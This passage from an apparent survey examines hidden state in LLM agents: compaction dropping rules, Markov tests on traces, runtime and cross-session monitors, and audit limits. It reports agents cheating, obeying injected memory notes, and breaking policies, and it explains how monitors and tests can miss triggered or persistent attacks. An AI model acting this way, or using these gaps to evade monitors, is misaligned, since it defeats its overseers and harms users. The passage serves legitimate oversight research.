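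Repeated compaction makes this worse. Salle and colleagues had coding agents rebuild a program from scratch under three rules against cheating. On average, the first summary left out about one of the rules, the tenth about two, and the thirtieth 2.65. Each summary is based on the one before it, so a rule left out of one cannot reappear in later ones. Models differed widely. GPT-5.3-Codex's summaries left out an average of 2.73 rules, compared with 0.51 for Claude Opus 4.6's.

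These losses may not affect the measure an operator is watching. For Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, task scores were about the same whether the harness compacted the context early and often or hardly at all. A trace-based model that predicts only success or failure would therefore gain little accuracy by distinguishing an agent that still has its rules from one that has lost them. However, the study does not show that losing the rules led to cheating, since the agents that cheated began before the first compaction.

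The loss may come from rewriting the context rather than shortening it. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) suggests this because agents fix as many software bugs when the harness replaces old tool results with placeholders as when it summarizes them. This is weak evidence about instructions because, as Salle and colleagues point out, both methods kept the original task prompt. Wang, Zhang and colleagues provide better evidence. They used a separate program to copy the user's instructions from the conversation and attach them to the summary. More than 90% of the instructions then survived, although the summaries themselves were no better.

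## Can traces alone reveal that state is missing?

If a model's labels leave out something important, traces can reveal the omission, because adding earlier steps will improve the model's predictions. But the standard tests miss some hidden state, and a failed test rarely identifies what is missing. TraceToChain, the method *Measuring the Unmeasurable* uses to fit Markov chains to traces, includes the most complete set of tests for agents.

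### How TraceToChain fits and tests a chain

TraceToChain first describes each step in numbers. These can record simple facts, such as the type of tool, the error code and whether the step was a retry, or a program can compute them from the agent's written reasoning. A clustering algorithm then groups similar steps, and each group becomes a label, so the analyst doesn't have to choose labels by hand. However, Kemeny and Snell's condition requires situations with the same label to have the same future, and two steps that look alike may have different futures.

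The chain has one state per label and two final states, success and failure. TraceToChain counts the transitions and adds one to each count, much as ProbGuard does. Let *Q* be the table of moves between labels, *r* the list of each label's chance of moving straight to success, and *s* a row that marks the starting label. The chance of success within *d* steps is then

*R*(*d*) = *s*(*I* + *Q* + *Q*² + … + *Q*ᵈ⁻¹)*r*

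The *k*th power of *Q* gives the likely labels of unfinished runs after *k* moves (*I* means no moves), and *r* gives the chance that they succeed on the next move. The chain has to pass both an order test and a timing test before anyone relies on *R*(*d*).

The order test compares the chain with a second-order model, which also uses the step before the current one. A better fit alone proves little, because a higher-order model can always fit the logged traces at least as well. Singer, Helic and colleagues (2014), in *Detecting Memory and Structure in Human Navigation Patterns Using Markov Chain Models*, demonstrated this with clicks that they had generated at random. The test therefore uses the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which includes a penalty for extra parameters:

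Δ = 2(*k*₂ − *k*₁) − 2(*ℓ*₂ − *ℓ*₁)

Here *k* is a model's number of parameters, *ℓ* is the logarithm of the probability it assigns to the logged traces, and the subscripts are the models' orders. The first-order chain passes if Δ is positive.

Suppose the refund agent's hidden note decides every claim, and only a payment check separates one decision from the next. With three labels and two final states, the first-order model has 12 parameters and the second-order model has 36, so the penalty is 48. The first-order model gives each decision a probability of 1/2. The second-order model also uses the previous decision, so it gives every decision after a customer's first a probability of 1. Each later decision therefore lowers Δ by 1.39, and 35 of them are enough to reject the first-order chain.

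The timing test uses only the number of steps that successful runs took. It is a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares the share of those runs that had finished by each step with the share the chain predicts, and takes the largest gap. With 200 successful runs, the test rejects the chain if that gap is above about 0.10.

Comparing when runs finish with what the fitted chain predicts can reveal hidden state that the order test misses. Suppose every run has the label Working until it succeeds, but a hidden note gives half the runs a 0.5 chance of finishing at each step and the other half a 0.1 chance. Runs last six steps on average, so the fitted chain gives every run a 1/6 chance per step. It predicts that 31% of runs will have finished by step two, but 47% have. The order test can't detect the difference between the two groups, because the last two labels are both Working whichever note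 a run has.

### Results on simulated traces

*Measuring the Unmeasurable* tried the tests on simulated traces of known order. When the traces came from a first-order chain with five labels, the combined test accepted all 30 sets of 300 traces. When the traces had second-order dependence, the order test rejected the first-order chain for all 15 sets, with Δ between −1,540 and −1,310, and the timing test rejected it for none.

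The refund agent shows that finishing times can contain no sign of such dependence. If a conversation is equally likely to end after a payment or a refusal, the note has no effect on the conversation's length. The chain then predicts the finishing times correctly but gets the sequence of decisions wrong.

For a harder test, the researchers simulated 400 runs for each of seven agent designs, with some noise and a few runs that stopped early. They fitted a chain to half the runs and compared its predictions with the other half. For each design, they measured the largest difference, at any step up to 50, between the predicted and observed shares of runs that had succeeded. This difference was 0.053 for the worst design, and the median across designs was 0.048. With 200 runs, chance alone could produce differences of about that size.

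This is good evidence that TraceToChain can recover a Markov chain when there is one. But the runs came from true Markov chains, so the experiment can't show whether real agents behave like them. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* leaves real trajectories from SWE-bench and τ-bench for later work, because the features that describe each step first need stable definitions.

The timing test also seems lenient. Its p-value is the chance of a gap at least as large as the observed one if the chain is correct. On the unseen runs, the lowest p-value for the seven correct chains was 0.776. A well-calibrated test would spread these p-values evenly between 0 and 1, so the lowest would be that high only about three times in 100,000. One likely reason is that success times are whole numbers of steps. *Nested sampling cross-checks using order statistics* (2020) notes that this kind of test rejects too rarely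 on discrete data.

Testing a chain on the same traces used to fit it makes missing state even harder to detect. *Empirical distribution of k-word matches in biological sequences* (2008) demonstrates the bias with 10,000 simulated samples, whose p-values were skewed toward 1. A timing test on unseen runs avoids this bias.

### A note that passes both tests

If the refund agent looks up the order before each payment check, as in the original example, two routine steps separate its decisions, and the second-order model fits no better than the first-order chain. The second-order model has 60 more parameters, so Δ is 120 and the first-order chain passes. More traces wouldn't change the result. The chain also passes the timing test, because the note still doesn't affect how long conversations last.

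TraceToChain would therefore accept a chain that puts the probability of paying all three of three claims at 0.125, when the true probability is 0.5. The same happens with any larger fixed number of routine steps between decisions.

Raising the order one step at a time doesn't necessarily help. An analyst who stops when an extra step brings no improvement would stop at order one, although order three predicts every later decision perfectly. Comparing orders one and three directly would reveal the dependence, but the penalty would be 600, so detecting it would take 433 later decisions instead of 35.

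A first-order chain can also pass because there is too little data. With 25 labels, the penalty for a second-order model is 31,200. On SWE-agent's traces, a second step of context lowered uncertainty by about 0.26 bits, which changes Δ by 0.36 per transition. At that rate, an analyst would need tens of thousands of transitions to reject the first-order chain.

When Singer and colleagues studied people clicking through websites, the order their methods favored depended on how they labeled the states. With each page as its own state, there were too many states for the data, and the methods favored order zero or one. The same kinds of methods favored order two or three when they grouped pages by topic.

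The choice of penalty also matters. *Markov Chain Order estimation with Conditional Mutual Information* (2013) explains that AIC may not find the right order even with unlimited data. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) does, but it performs worse on small samples.

### Comparing repeated runs

*Measuring the Unmeasurable* also describes a check for conditions that several runs share. Suppose a run succeeds with probability 0.9 on half of the tasks and 0.3 on the other half, so the overall success rate is 0.6. If four runs of a task were independent at that rate, all four would succeed with probability 0.6⁴, or 0.13. The true probability is (0.9⁴ + 0.3⁴)/2, or 0.33, because nearly all the cases of four successes come from the easier tasks. The chance of at least one success is 0.88, lower than the 0.97 that independence predicts.

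The general result applies when trials share a condition *ξ* that gives each of them a success probability *p*(*ξ*), and are otherwise independent:

E[*p*(*ξ*)ᵏ] ≥ (E[*p*(*ξ*)])ᵏ

The left side is the true chance that all *k* trials succeed, averaged over the possible conditions, and the right side is the chance predicted by assuming the trials are independent. For two or more trials, the sides are equal only if *p* is the same under every condition. With two trials, the gap equals the variance of *p*, which is 0.09 in the example.

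A large gap is therefore evidence that conditions vary, but it doesn't identify which condition. The cause could be task difficulty, an unreliable payment service or notes in the agent's memory. An analyst could rule out difficulty by repeating one task in batches on different days, but any remaining gap could come from the service or the notes. The inequality also assumes that one trial doesn't affect the next, which may be false for an agent that saves notes between trials.

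Hidden state can also leave no gap. If each run independently has a 10% chance of starting with a faulty note, the formula is exact, even though the note affects every step within its run.

### Tests for longer dependence

Researchers in reinforcement learning, in which programs learn from rewards, have developed tests that use steps from further back. Under the Markov property, the past and the future are unrelated once the present state is known. Shi, Wan and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Markov Decision Process Fit the Data*, test for this property by predicting each step forward from the one before it and backward from the one after it. They multiply the forward error at one step by the backward error at an earlier step and average the products. If the Markov property holds, the average should be close to zero.

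This approach can detect the note that TraceToChain misses. If a payment is scored as 1 and a refusal as 0, the forward and backward predictions are both 0.5 at each decision. Both errors are +0.5 when the note is "approved" and −0.5 when it is "refused", so their product for two successive decisions is always 0.25. Shi and colleagues' experiments compare steps two to ten apart, which would cover up to nine routine steps between decisions.

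They also use the test to choose an order, raising the order until the test no longer rejects it. On hourly records from six people with type 1 diabetes, the p-values for orders one to four were 0, 0, 0.001 and 0.068, so with a threshold of 0.01 the procedure stopped at order four.

If the test rejects every order up to a chosen limit, the analyst concludes that there is a hidden state. Shi and colleagues tried this on a problem much like the refund agent's note. A tiger stays behind one of two doors, and an agent that listens hears it behind the correct door 70% of the time. They tested orders from one to ten on 50 to 200 traces, at a 10% significance level. In almost all settings, the test rejected the Markov property well over half the time. When they added the tiger's location to the state, the rejection rate fell to about the level expected by chance.

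*Testing for the Markov Property in Time Series* (Zhou, Shi and colleagues, 2023) presents a related test that uses neural networks to handle records with many variables.

Another approach measures how much history improves prediction. *Quantifying First-Order Markov Violations in Noisy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) scores the links between steps that are more than one apart. *Prediction-Based Markov Violation Scores for Detecting Non-Markovian Observations in Reinforcement Learning* (Mysore, 2026) instead predicts the next observation from the current one, then measures how much two earlier steps reduce the remaining error. Mysore tested the score by adding noise that carried over from step to step. As the carryover grew stronger, the score rose in 7 of 16 combinations of task and learning method but fell in 8. Mysore attributes the drops to the initial predictor learning the noise pattern,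 which left nothing for the earlier steps to explain.

The score also depended on what the agent was doing. In a pole-balancing task, Mysore hid the cart's speed and the pole's rate of rotation. The score was 0.421 for a trained agent but 0.002 for one that moved at random, although the same information was hidden from both. Similarly, an agent's traces from easy tasks could show no sign of state that matters in harder ones.

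A simpler check multiplies the one-step table by itself to predict moves over several steps, then compares the result with the log. This would detect the refund agent's note. Three steps after a payment, if there is another claim, the multiplied table gives payment and refusal equal chances, but the log shows only payments at that step. But a process can pass this check for any number of steps without being Markov. Suppose an agent decides claims in groups of three, choosing the first two at random and paying the third only if the first two differ. Any two decisions look like independent coin tosses, but the first two in each group determine the third. *On positively divisible non-Markovian processes* (2024) analyzes other such processes, including a classic example by the mathematician William Feller.

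An analyst can check for drift within runs by fitting separate tables to early and late steps. This would detect the falling failure rate in the earlier example of the faulty notes, but the same pattern would appear if every run really became safer.

### History in real conversations

Real language models also show dependence beyond the last step. In *Old Habits Die Hard*, Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026) recorded whether each answer in a conversation contained a behavior such as refusal or a factual error. They added the probability that the behavior repeats to the probability that its absence repeats. The sum would be 1 if the previous answer made no difference, but it averaged 1.31 across three open-weight models. Answers two and three turns back also helped predict the next one, though less than the latest answer.

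Some of this persistence may come from the questions, because the researchers placed similar ones next to each other, and a model that refuses two similar requests in a row may be reacting to each separately. In a further test on Llama 3.1 8B, they compared answers to the same question after different previous answers. The sums for the two refusal datasets were 1.17 and 1.05, compared with three-model averages of 1.57 and 1.59 in the main experiment. The comparison is rough because the models and questions differ, but it suggests that the choice of questions explains much of the persistence.

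### What a failure or a pass means

A clear failure means that a chain with these labels and fixed probabilities does not describe the traces. The missing information may still be in the log. The analyst can check by splitting a label using a logged detail, such as the size of a refund. If the new chain passes with enough data, the original labels were probably too coarse. If it still fails, the cause could be hidden state, drift, a mixture of tasks or dependence on older visible steps.

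Traces alone can't completely separate hidden state from a long visible memory. In *On Classifying Processes* (2005), Morvai and Weiss study stationary sequences of two symbols, meaning sequences whose probabilities don't change over time. For any such sequence and any length *N*, some Markov chain of order *N* or less gives the same probabilities to every stretch of *N* symbols. They also prove that no test can always determine whether some finite order is enough, even with unlimited data. But their *Order Estimation of Markov Chains* (2005) gives a method that eventually determines whether the order is below a chosen limit.

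Showing that hidden state is the cause requires changing that state and observing the effect, as Leong did by removing the memory-recall tool.

A pass means only that the test found no dependence of the kind it can detect, with these labels and this much data. It gives some support for forecasts of the quantity tested, such as the share of runs that succeed within the number of steps the traces cover, but not for claims about whole sequences of decisions or about conditions absent from the log. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* recommends publishing the step features, the number of states and both test results with every estimate. Reporting the highest order tested and the number of traces would also help readers judge what the tests could have missed.

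## What does hidden state do to runtime monitoring?

A runtime monitor has to judge one particular run while there is still time to stop it, so a risk estimate that is correct on average may not help. Take two runs of the refund agent that have both reached the label Lookup. In one, the agent's memory contains a note that this customer's claims need no checking, and the chance of a wrongful payment is 40%. In the other there is no such note, and the chance is 2%. If 10% of runs have the note, a trace-based monitor gives every run at Lookup the same risk:

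0.1 × 0.40 + 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.058

With an alarm level of 10%, the monitor raises no alarm in either run. Lowering the level to 5% wouldn't help, because the monitor would then stop every run that reaches Lookup.

Now suppose the monitor stores one earlier event. The agent normally asks for a photo of the damage, but it skips this request in 50% of runs with the note and 5% of runs without it. A skipped request is ten times as likely with the note, so seeing one raises the odds of a note from 1:9 to 10:9, a probability of 53%. The estimated risk becomes 0.53 × 0.40 + 0.47 × 0.02, or about 22%, and the monitor raises an alarm without having read the note. A model that tracks a latent state repeats this kind of update at every step.

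### One step, one session or many

A step monitor evaluates only the current step or visible state. ProbGuard is a step monitor because it looks up the risk for the current state. A session monitor keeps everything since the session began, so it can account for a photo request the agent skipped ten steps ago. A cross-session monitor also keeps a record of earlier sessions, so on Tuesday it can account for a request the agent skipped on Monday.

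The third kind matters when the agent's memory goes back further than the session. *MemHarmBench* (2026), a benchmark for attacks that persist between sessions, gives an example. In one session, an imported note tells the agent to name a firm called Harbor Clearing in future expense summaries, and the agent stores this as a default rule. When the user asks for a routine summary in a later session, the agent writes one that names Harbor Clearing as the recipient instead of Northstar Travel. To a monitor that reads only the later session, this looks like an ordinary request and a finished task.

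### Rules that depend on earlier events

Some rules are impossible to check from a single step. Kahani, Barati and Addae (2026), in *Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents*, built a session monitor called C-Trace for four principles of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. It labels each message and tool call with the personal data it carries and the purposes it serves, then checks four rules before letting it through:

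- **Consent:** using data for a purpose such as marketing requires an earlier consent event for that purpose, unless the purpose is exempt.
- **Purpose:** every purpose must be on a list declared in advance.
- **Minimization:** a tool call may carry only the kinds of data that its purposes need.
- **Erasure:** after a person's deletion request, no later event may disclose that person's data.

The researchers tested agents for a shop, an airline, a medical service and a bank, all running on gpt-4o-mini. They had the agents carry out requests without refusing, so that the results would reflect only the monitor. For each rule, they ran 400 conversations that attempted to get an agent to break it. They compared C-Trace with a keyword filter and with Presidio, Microsoft's software for detecting personal data, neither of which keeps history. The table gives the share of conversations in which a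 violation got through, averaged over the four agents.

| Rule | No monitor | Keyword filter | Presidio | C-Trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consent | 80% | 78% | 78% | 0% |
| Purpose | 60% | 49% | 55% | 0% |
| Minimization | 77% | 0% | 18% | 0% |
| Erasure | 43% | 41% | 41% | 0% |

The two filters stopped most or all of the excessive data collection, because a government ID number is recognizable on its own. They hardly affected violations of the consent and erasure rules, because a marketing email looks the same whether or not the customer agreed to it, and a home address looks the same before and after a deletion request.

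Kahani and colleagues also attribute the missed purpose violations to missing history, but their formula for the purpose rule compares an event's purposes with a fixed list. A filter with that list might have caught many of these violations without storing any history, although it would sometimes need the user's request to identify the purpose. The clearest evidence that monitoring needs history is therefore in the consent and erasure rows.

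The harmless conversations don't fully test the benefit of history either. They are ordinary support requests and cases where users volunteer sensitive details. For the shop, a filter that blocked every marketing email would have stopped the unapproved ones without raising a false alarm on these conversations. It would wrongly block emails only to customers who had agreed to receive marketing.

C-Trace's perfect score also depends on it labeling every event correctly. The researchers acknowledge that it then catches every violation by construction. If labels are missing or wrong, it can make mistakes even though it remembers every event. When the researchers randomly hid 10% of the data labels, C-Trace missed up to 12% of the violations of a given rule. With half the labels hidden, it missed up to 60%. Adding wrong labels at a 10% rate produced false alarms in up to 16% of harmless conversations.

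C-Trace is designed to ignore some of its input. If a customer writes "I already consented to marketing yesterday", the monitor doesn't count this as consent, because only the application's own consent mechanism can record consent. But the rules check the trace of the current session, so a genuine consent or deletion request from yesterday would have to be added to today's trace, for example from a stored register.

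### Facts that no transcript contains

Even a complete record of the conversation is not enough to detect a violation when the deciding fact is in another system. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (Wu and Gong, 2026) studies violations with no attacker involved. In one example, a user asks an agent to share an onboarding folder with a new engineer. The agent shares all three files, but one is a staffing document that only managers and the personnel department may see. Neither its title nor the tool's reply indicates that it is restricted.

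Other cases depend on the order of events. Suppose an agent reads a document that a business partner may see, then a confidential financial report, and then sends the partner a summary of both. Reading each document is harmless, and the violation occurs only when the agent sends the summary.

In Wu and Gong's tests, five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, broke the hidden policies in 90% to 98% of the 60 risky cases. A checker that looked only at content judged 68.8% of all runs correctly. Wu and Gong also built a checker that had the organization's records and tracked which documents the agent had read. Before allowing an action, it tried the action on a copy of the records to see whether the result would break a rule. It judged 93.0% of runs correctly. The researchers wrote the records themselves, so this checker had better information than a real company could probably supply.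 They describe the conditions as favorable.

When the hidden state is a memory store, a monitor can sometimes inspect it at the moment it becomes relevant. Al-Tawaha and colleagues point out that a stored entry can cause a violation only after the system retrieves it. They propose a monitor that reads the request and the retrieved entries and predicts, before the agent answers, whether a violation will occur. The monitor could then remove an entry, run the agent without memory, or send the case for verification. In the refund example, it would read the note directly instead of inferring it from a skipped photo request.

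### How much history helps

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) is the largest comparison of step and session monitors. It contains about 6,200 transcripts with two kinds of misuse. In a decomposition attack, a user splits a harmful goal into requests that each look innocent. In a prompt injection, a harmful instruction arrives in a tool result, such as an email, and the agent follows it.

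The benchmark also measures timing. A flag counts as timely if it comes after the agent first commits to something harmful but no later than the step that carries out the overall goal. The table gives results for monitors running on Gemma 4 26B, an open-weight Google model, with false alarms limited to 10% of harmless runs.

| What the monitor reads and judges | Decomposition: flagged | Timely | Injection: flagged | Timely |
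|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current message; judges the action | 78% | 33% | 82% | 62% |
| Whole run so far; judges the action | 94% | 43% | 99.7% | 95% |
| Whole run so far; judges all the requests | 96% | 17% | – | – |
| Quotes from the run so far; judges the agent | 93% | 50% | 99.5% | 90% |

The first two rows are the best test of whether history helps a monitor, since both monitors judge the agent's current action. History helped with both attacks, even though a prompt injection can take effect within two messages. But with Qwen3.5 2B, the smallest model tested, reading the whole run lowered the share of injections flagged from 59% to 46%. A small model may not be able to use so much text.

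History can also make a monitor worse if the monitor judges the wrong thing. The third monitor rates everything in the conversation, so it reacts to a malicious instruction whether or not the agent follows it. In the harmless injection runs, the instruction is present but the agent ignores it. The monitor's false-alarm rate was at least 63% at every usable threshold, so the table has no result for it.

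The timing results are less reliable because the researchers picked the best threshold after seeing the test data. When they instead set it in advance using separate harmless runs, the whole-run monitor that judges actions flagged only 21% of harmful runs on time in decomposition attacks, and another 74% too early. The monitor that sees one message flagged 33% on time. With Qwen3.6 27B, the whole-run monitor kept a small lead, at 40% to 36%.

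An early flag isn't necessarily a mistake. Pramod and colleagues examined 21 early flags and found that 18 were for preparation, such as drafting a phishing email, which their definition of harm excludes. An operator who wants to investigate suspicious users might welcome such warnings, while one who wants to avoid interrupting legitimate work might not.

### When monitors do better with less

Pramod and colleagues adapted the method in the last row of the table from a 2026 study by Arike and colleagues, which found that monitors often do better when shown less. One call to a language model picks out at least five quotes from the run that bear on whether the agent is suspicious. A second call is given only those quotes and the user's first message, and returns a score.

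On Gemma 4, this method produced the highest share of timely flags for decomposition attacks but did slightly worse than the whole-run monitor on injections. On Qwen3.6 27B, it was behind on both. These results don't show that a monitor can work without history, because the method's first call still reads all of it. Only the final judgment is based on less text.

Selecting what a monitor reads may matter more when the record covers many sessions. *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) compared three monitors running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The first judged each session separately and raised an alarm if any looked bad. The second read the full log of user messages from all sessions. The third read at most 50 entries from that log, which a program had selected as the most informative.

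| Monitor | Attacks caught, of 26 | False alarms, of 14 ordinary cases | False alarms, of 14 suspicious-looking but harmless cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each session separately | 26 | 3 | 9 |
| Full log | 23 | 0 | 7 |
| 50 selected entries | 25 | 0 | 3 |

These attacks were all visible in at least one session, so the test can't show that a longer record catches attacks that session monitors miss. It does suggest that a longer record can reduce false alarms, because a monitor that judges each session separately has many chances to raise one. If each harmless session had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in 30 sessions would be 26%.

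The full log fit easily into the model's context, so missing text did not cause the three misses. Selecting entries seems to have made the relevant evidence easier to find, but the third monitor also had a prompt written for those entries, which may have helped. This is a small study by one author at a security company, and the results of the second and third monitors differ by only two attacks.

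### False alarms and faulty summaries

Even a correct calculation produces many unnecessary alarms when the hidden condition is rare. In the refund example, the agent skips the photo request in 9.5% of all runs. Of those runs, 53% have the note and 22% would end in a wrongful payment, so nearly four in five alarms would stop a run that was going to end harmlessly. The agent still asks for the photo in half of the runs with the note, and the monitor would miss those.

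Memory can also make a monitor keep reacting to a possible harm that never happens. Pramod and colleagues created versions of their decomposition attacks in which the agent refuses at what would have been its first harmful action. At thresholds that flag about 10% of ordinary harmless runs, the Gemma 4 monitor that sees one message flagged 28% of these runs, while the one that judges the same actions with the whole run in view flagged 47%. The whole-run version flagged more on all nine models for which the researchers had a comparable threshold. The users in these runs did have a harmful goal, so not every operator would call the flags false, but the agent had not yet done anything harmful.

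Rereading also costs money. If a monitor rereads a 100-message run after every message, it processes 5,050 messages in total, while a step monitor processes 100. Summaries reduce this cost. In *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues describe how Anthropic uses layers of summaries to monitor agents that operate a computer. They call the method promising but early research.

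A summary can mislead the monitor that relies on it. Pramod and colleagues tried a monitor in which one model call summarized the untrusted text and another gave the verdict. About a quarter of harmless runs received the highest possible score, so no threshold could keep false alarms to 10%. According to a follow-up check, most of these scores arose because the summary made the second call more likely to report harm. The monitor that passed on exact quotes didn't have this problem. This result comes from one experimental design on one model, but it is a reason to keep the original words where possible.

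A small error rate in a summary can cause many extra alarms. Suppose the refund monitor keeps a summary that wrongly reports a skipped photo request in 10% of the runs where no request was skipped. The report then appears in 55% of runs with the note and 14.5% of runs without it. Because the report is now only 3.8 times as likely with the note, it raises the estimated risk to 13% instead of 22%. That is still above the alarm level, so the monitor stops 18.6% of all runs, about twice as many as before. Only 30% of the stopped runs have the note.

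### Who keeps the record

Cross-session monitoring requires storing what users and agents have said, which many businesses object to. Some pay for zero data retention, under which the provider deletes prompts and responses after processing each request. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that its existing safety checks for these customers evaluate each interaction separately, although some serious risks may be visible only across several interactions.

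In June 2026, Anthropic began keeping prompts and outputs from its most capable models for 30 days, including for business customers who had zero retention. Its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of an attacker who rewords the same request hundreds of times, hoping one version gets past the model's safeguards. By default, no employee can read the stored conversations, and a permanent log records any access for review.

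Many customers, especially in regulated industries, found this hard to accept. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a compromise in which customers can hold the record in their own cloud storage under their own encryption keys. Anthropic's automated systems analyze a rolling window of traffic and send any warnings to the customer, whose staff review them. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the system entered public beta in November 2026. OpenAI has been testing a similar approach, in which it would receive a narrow safety signal without seeing the prompts or responses behind it, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026).

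These arrangements change who can read the record, but someone still has to keep it. Under the erasure rule, for example, a monitor can enforce a deletion request in later sessions only if it keeps something that identifies the person who asked to be forgotten, even if that is just a scrambled version of their email address.

Deleting old records protects privacy but also limits what the monitor can detect. If the refund agent saves a harmful note in January and first acts on it in March, a 30-day record will no longer include the session where it saved the note, unless an earlier warning led someone to keep that session longer.

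## What can an audit of such an agent establish?

An audit has to support conclusions about future runs, whereas a monitor judges a run already under way. The audit's evidence is a finite set of tests on a system whose memory, reasoning and tool state the auditor may not see.

### Moore's theorem

In 1956, Edward Moore proved a limit on what such tests can establish. As *Bell's Theorem from Moore's Theorem* (2012) explains, for any machine and any finite experiment on it, other machines would have given the same responses. A further experiment would tell these machines apart, but still other machines would match the original's responses in that experiment too.

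Vaandrager and Melse (2024) point out in *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines* that a machine can behave as intended for the length of the longest test and differently after that. The refund agent, for example, lost its 500-dollar limit after step 150, so traces of 100 steps could not reveal the problem. Longer tests would have caught it, but not an agent that changes after those tests end.

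Auditors can still draw conclusions if they make an assumption about the agent, such as that it doesn't count its steps. *Building the Observer into the System* (2014) compares such assumptions to scientific hypotheses, which later observations can refute. Tests cannot prove the assumption, so auditors need some other reason to believe it, such as knowledge of how the agent works.

### What extra states cost

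In conformance testing, engineers check whether a black box behaves as its specification requires, and they usually assume a limit on its number of states. Vasilevskii and Chow independently developed the standard method in the 1970s. Kocsis, Koenders and colleagues (2026), in *Complete Test Suites for Effectful Automata*, describe each test as three sequences joined together:

- an access sequence, which should bring the machine to a particular state of the specification
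- up to *d* + 1 arbitrary inputs, where *d* is the number of extra states the machine may have
- a distinguishing sequence, whose outputs help to identify the state the machine has reached

If a deterministic machine has at most *d* extra states and passes every such test, it matches the specification on all inputs, however long.

Suppose a payment record is either open or locked, and the only inputs are a toggle and a refund request, which succeeds only if the record is open. The access sequences are "do nothing" and "toggle", and the refund request distinguishes the two states. With no extra states, the middle part can be empty or either input, which gives 2 × 3 = 6 tests, including one duplicate. With four extra states, there are 63 possible middle parts and 126 tests.

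With *a* inputs and *d* extra states, the middle part multiplies the number of tests by about *a*^(*d*+1). For ten inputs and four extra states, that factor is 100,000. According to *Complementing Model Learning with Mutation-Based Fuzzing* (2016), the total length of the tests is at worst proportional to this factor times the cube of the number of states in the specification.

Hidden memory makes *d* large quickly because each additional yes-or-no variable can double the number of states, as Vaandrager and Melse point out. If a refund agent should have ten states, a hidden note with two possible values could give it twenty. Then *d* is ten, and with ten inputs the factor is 10¹¹.

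A combination lock shows why better test design can't remove this growth. Suppose the agent pays a fraudulent claim only after receiving five particular messages in a row, each chosen from ten possible messages. The agent needs only four extra states to remember how much of the sequence it has received, but an auditor who doesn't know the sequence may have to try all 100,000 combinations.

An assumption about where the extra states are can be more useful than a limit on how many there are. Vaandrager and Melse prove that the standard tests for *k* extra states also work for every machine whose states are all at most *k* inputs away from the end of some access sequence. With ten access sequences, ten inputs and *k* = 4, such a machine could have about 100,000 states. The assumption would cover an agent that goes wrong soon after a familiar situation, but not one that changes only after 60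 rounds of customer ratings.

### When the agent is random

These results assume a deterministic machine, a fixed list of inputs and a known limit on the number of states. Language-model agents rarely meet any of these conditions. Customers can write anything, so the auditor has to group their messages into types, and two messages of the same type may have different effects. A memory store can hold so many different texts that a limit on the number of states is not useful.

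Because the agent's output is partly random, one correct response doesn't show that it will always respond correctly. The auditor has to repeat each test and estimate how often the agent fails. *A Testing Scenario for Probabilistic Processes* (Cheung, Stoelinga and Vaandrager, 2007) defines testing for random systems using statistical tests on repeated runs. If an agent passes 300 independent runs of one test, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate in that test is about 1%. Testing all 100,000 combinations this way would take 30 million runs.

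The 1% limit applies only to the starting state of those 300 runs. If the agent never fails with an empty memory but fails 30% of the time with a full one, testing it with an empty memory will not reveal the 30% failure rate. More runs from the same starting state would not help, just as more traces do not remove the misspecification that ProbGuard's guarantee does not cover.

Auditors can run fewer tests by choosing them selectively. ProbBBC, the method in *Probabilistic Black-Box Checking via Active MDP Learning* (2023), learns a probabilistic model of a system, uses it to find inputs that may break a requirement, and tests those inputs on the real system. A trace-based model could guide an audit in the same way. Any failure the auditor confirmed on the real agent would be genuine even if the model were wrong, but a wrong model could steer the tests away from other failures.

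### Tests that start from an empty memory

Most agent tests start from a clean state, although deployed agents accumulate state as they run. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, notes that the benchmarks WorkArena, OSWorld and AppWorld reset the environment for each task. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes a simulator for testing customer-service agents before release. The simulator ran batches of 100 conversations in under ten minutes and caught faulty tool calls, but tools that would normally change records returned artificial responses, so the tests did not cover persistent state or side effects.

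*Plant, Persist, Trigger* (Li, Li and colleagues, May 2026) reported that agents could resist direct attacks and complete ordinary tasks but still fail when they later reused stored state. The study covered seven models. Attacks within a single request succeeded in 0.5% to 14.1% of cases on average, depending on the type of attack. When the harmful content reached the agent through its earlier conversation, memory or saved skills, the averages ranged from 25.7% to 68.9%. Six of the seven models still completed more than 60% of users' ordinary tasks, so a test of usefulness alone would not have revealed the problem.

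The models that best resisted direct attacks weren't always the safer ones either, because some rankings reversed when agents reused stored state. Starting a new session didn't remove the risk. Some stored content that had caused no harm at first did so in a later session, although part of the added harm came from giving the attack a second chance. Most tests used simulated tools, but attacks also succeeded about 40% of the time against two models using real tools in isolated workspaces.

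Unfinished work can have a similar effect. Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, tested four model setups on 20 scenarios. The agents took a prohibited action in 0% to 5% of scenarios on normal tasks, and in 40% to 95% when they resumed work that was already unsafe. The rate for resumed work was also 5 to 45 percentage points higher than when a user directly requested the same harmful outcome, so the inherited work had an effect of its own. The researchers used a modified model to write the unsafe histories, so these rates don't measure how often agents would fail in ordinary use.

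### Starting from saved states

Auditors can test for such effects by saving the state left by earlier work and starting each test from a fresh copy. Li, Liu and colleagues did this for coding agents in *SWE-Residual* (2026). They collected 198 states in which an earlier agent had declared a task finished although hidden tests still failed. Each new agent received the original request and the inherited work, with no warning that anything was wrong. The table compares the new agents' success rates from these states with their rates on the same tasks from a clean start.

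| Agent | Code repositories: clean | Inherited | Whole machines: clean | Inherited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 72.2% | 20.0% | 47.6% | 14.3% |
| Qwen-3.8-Flash | 51.1% | 30.6% | 33.3% | 12.7% |
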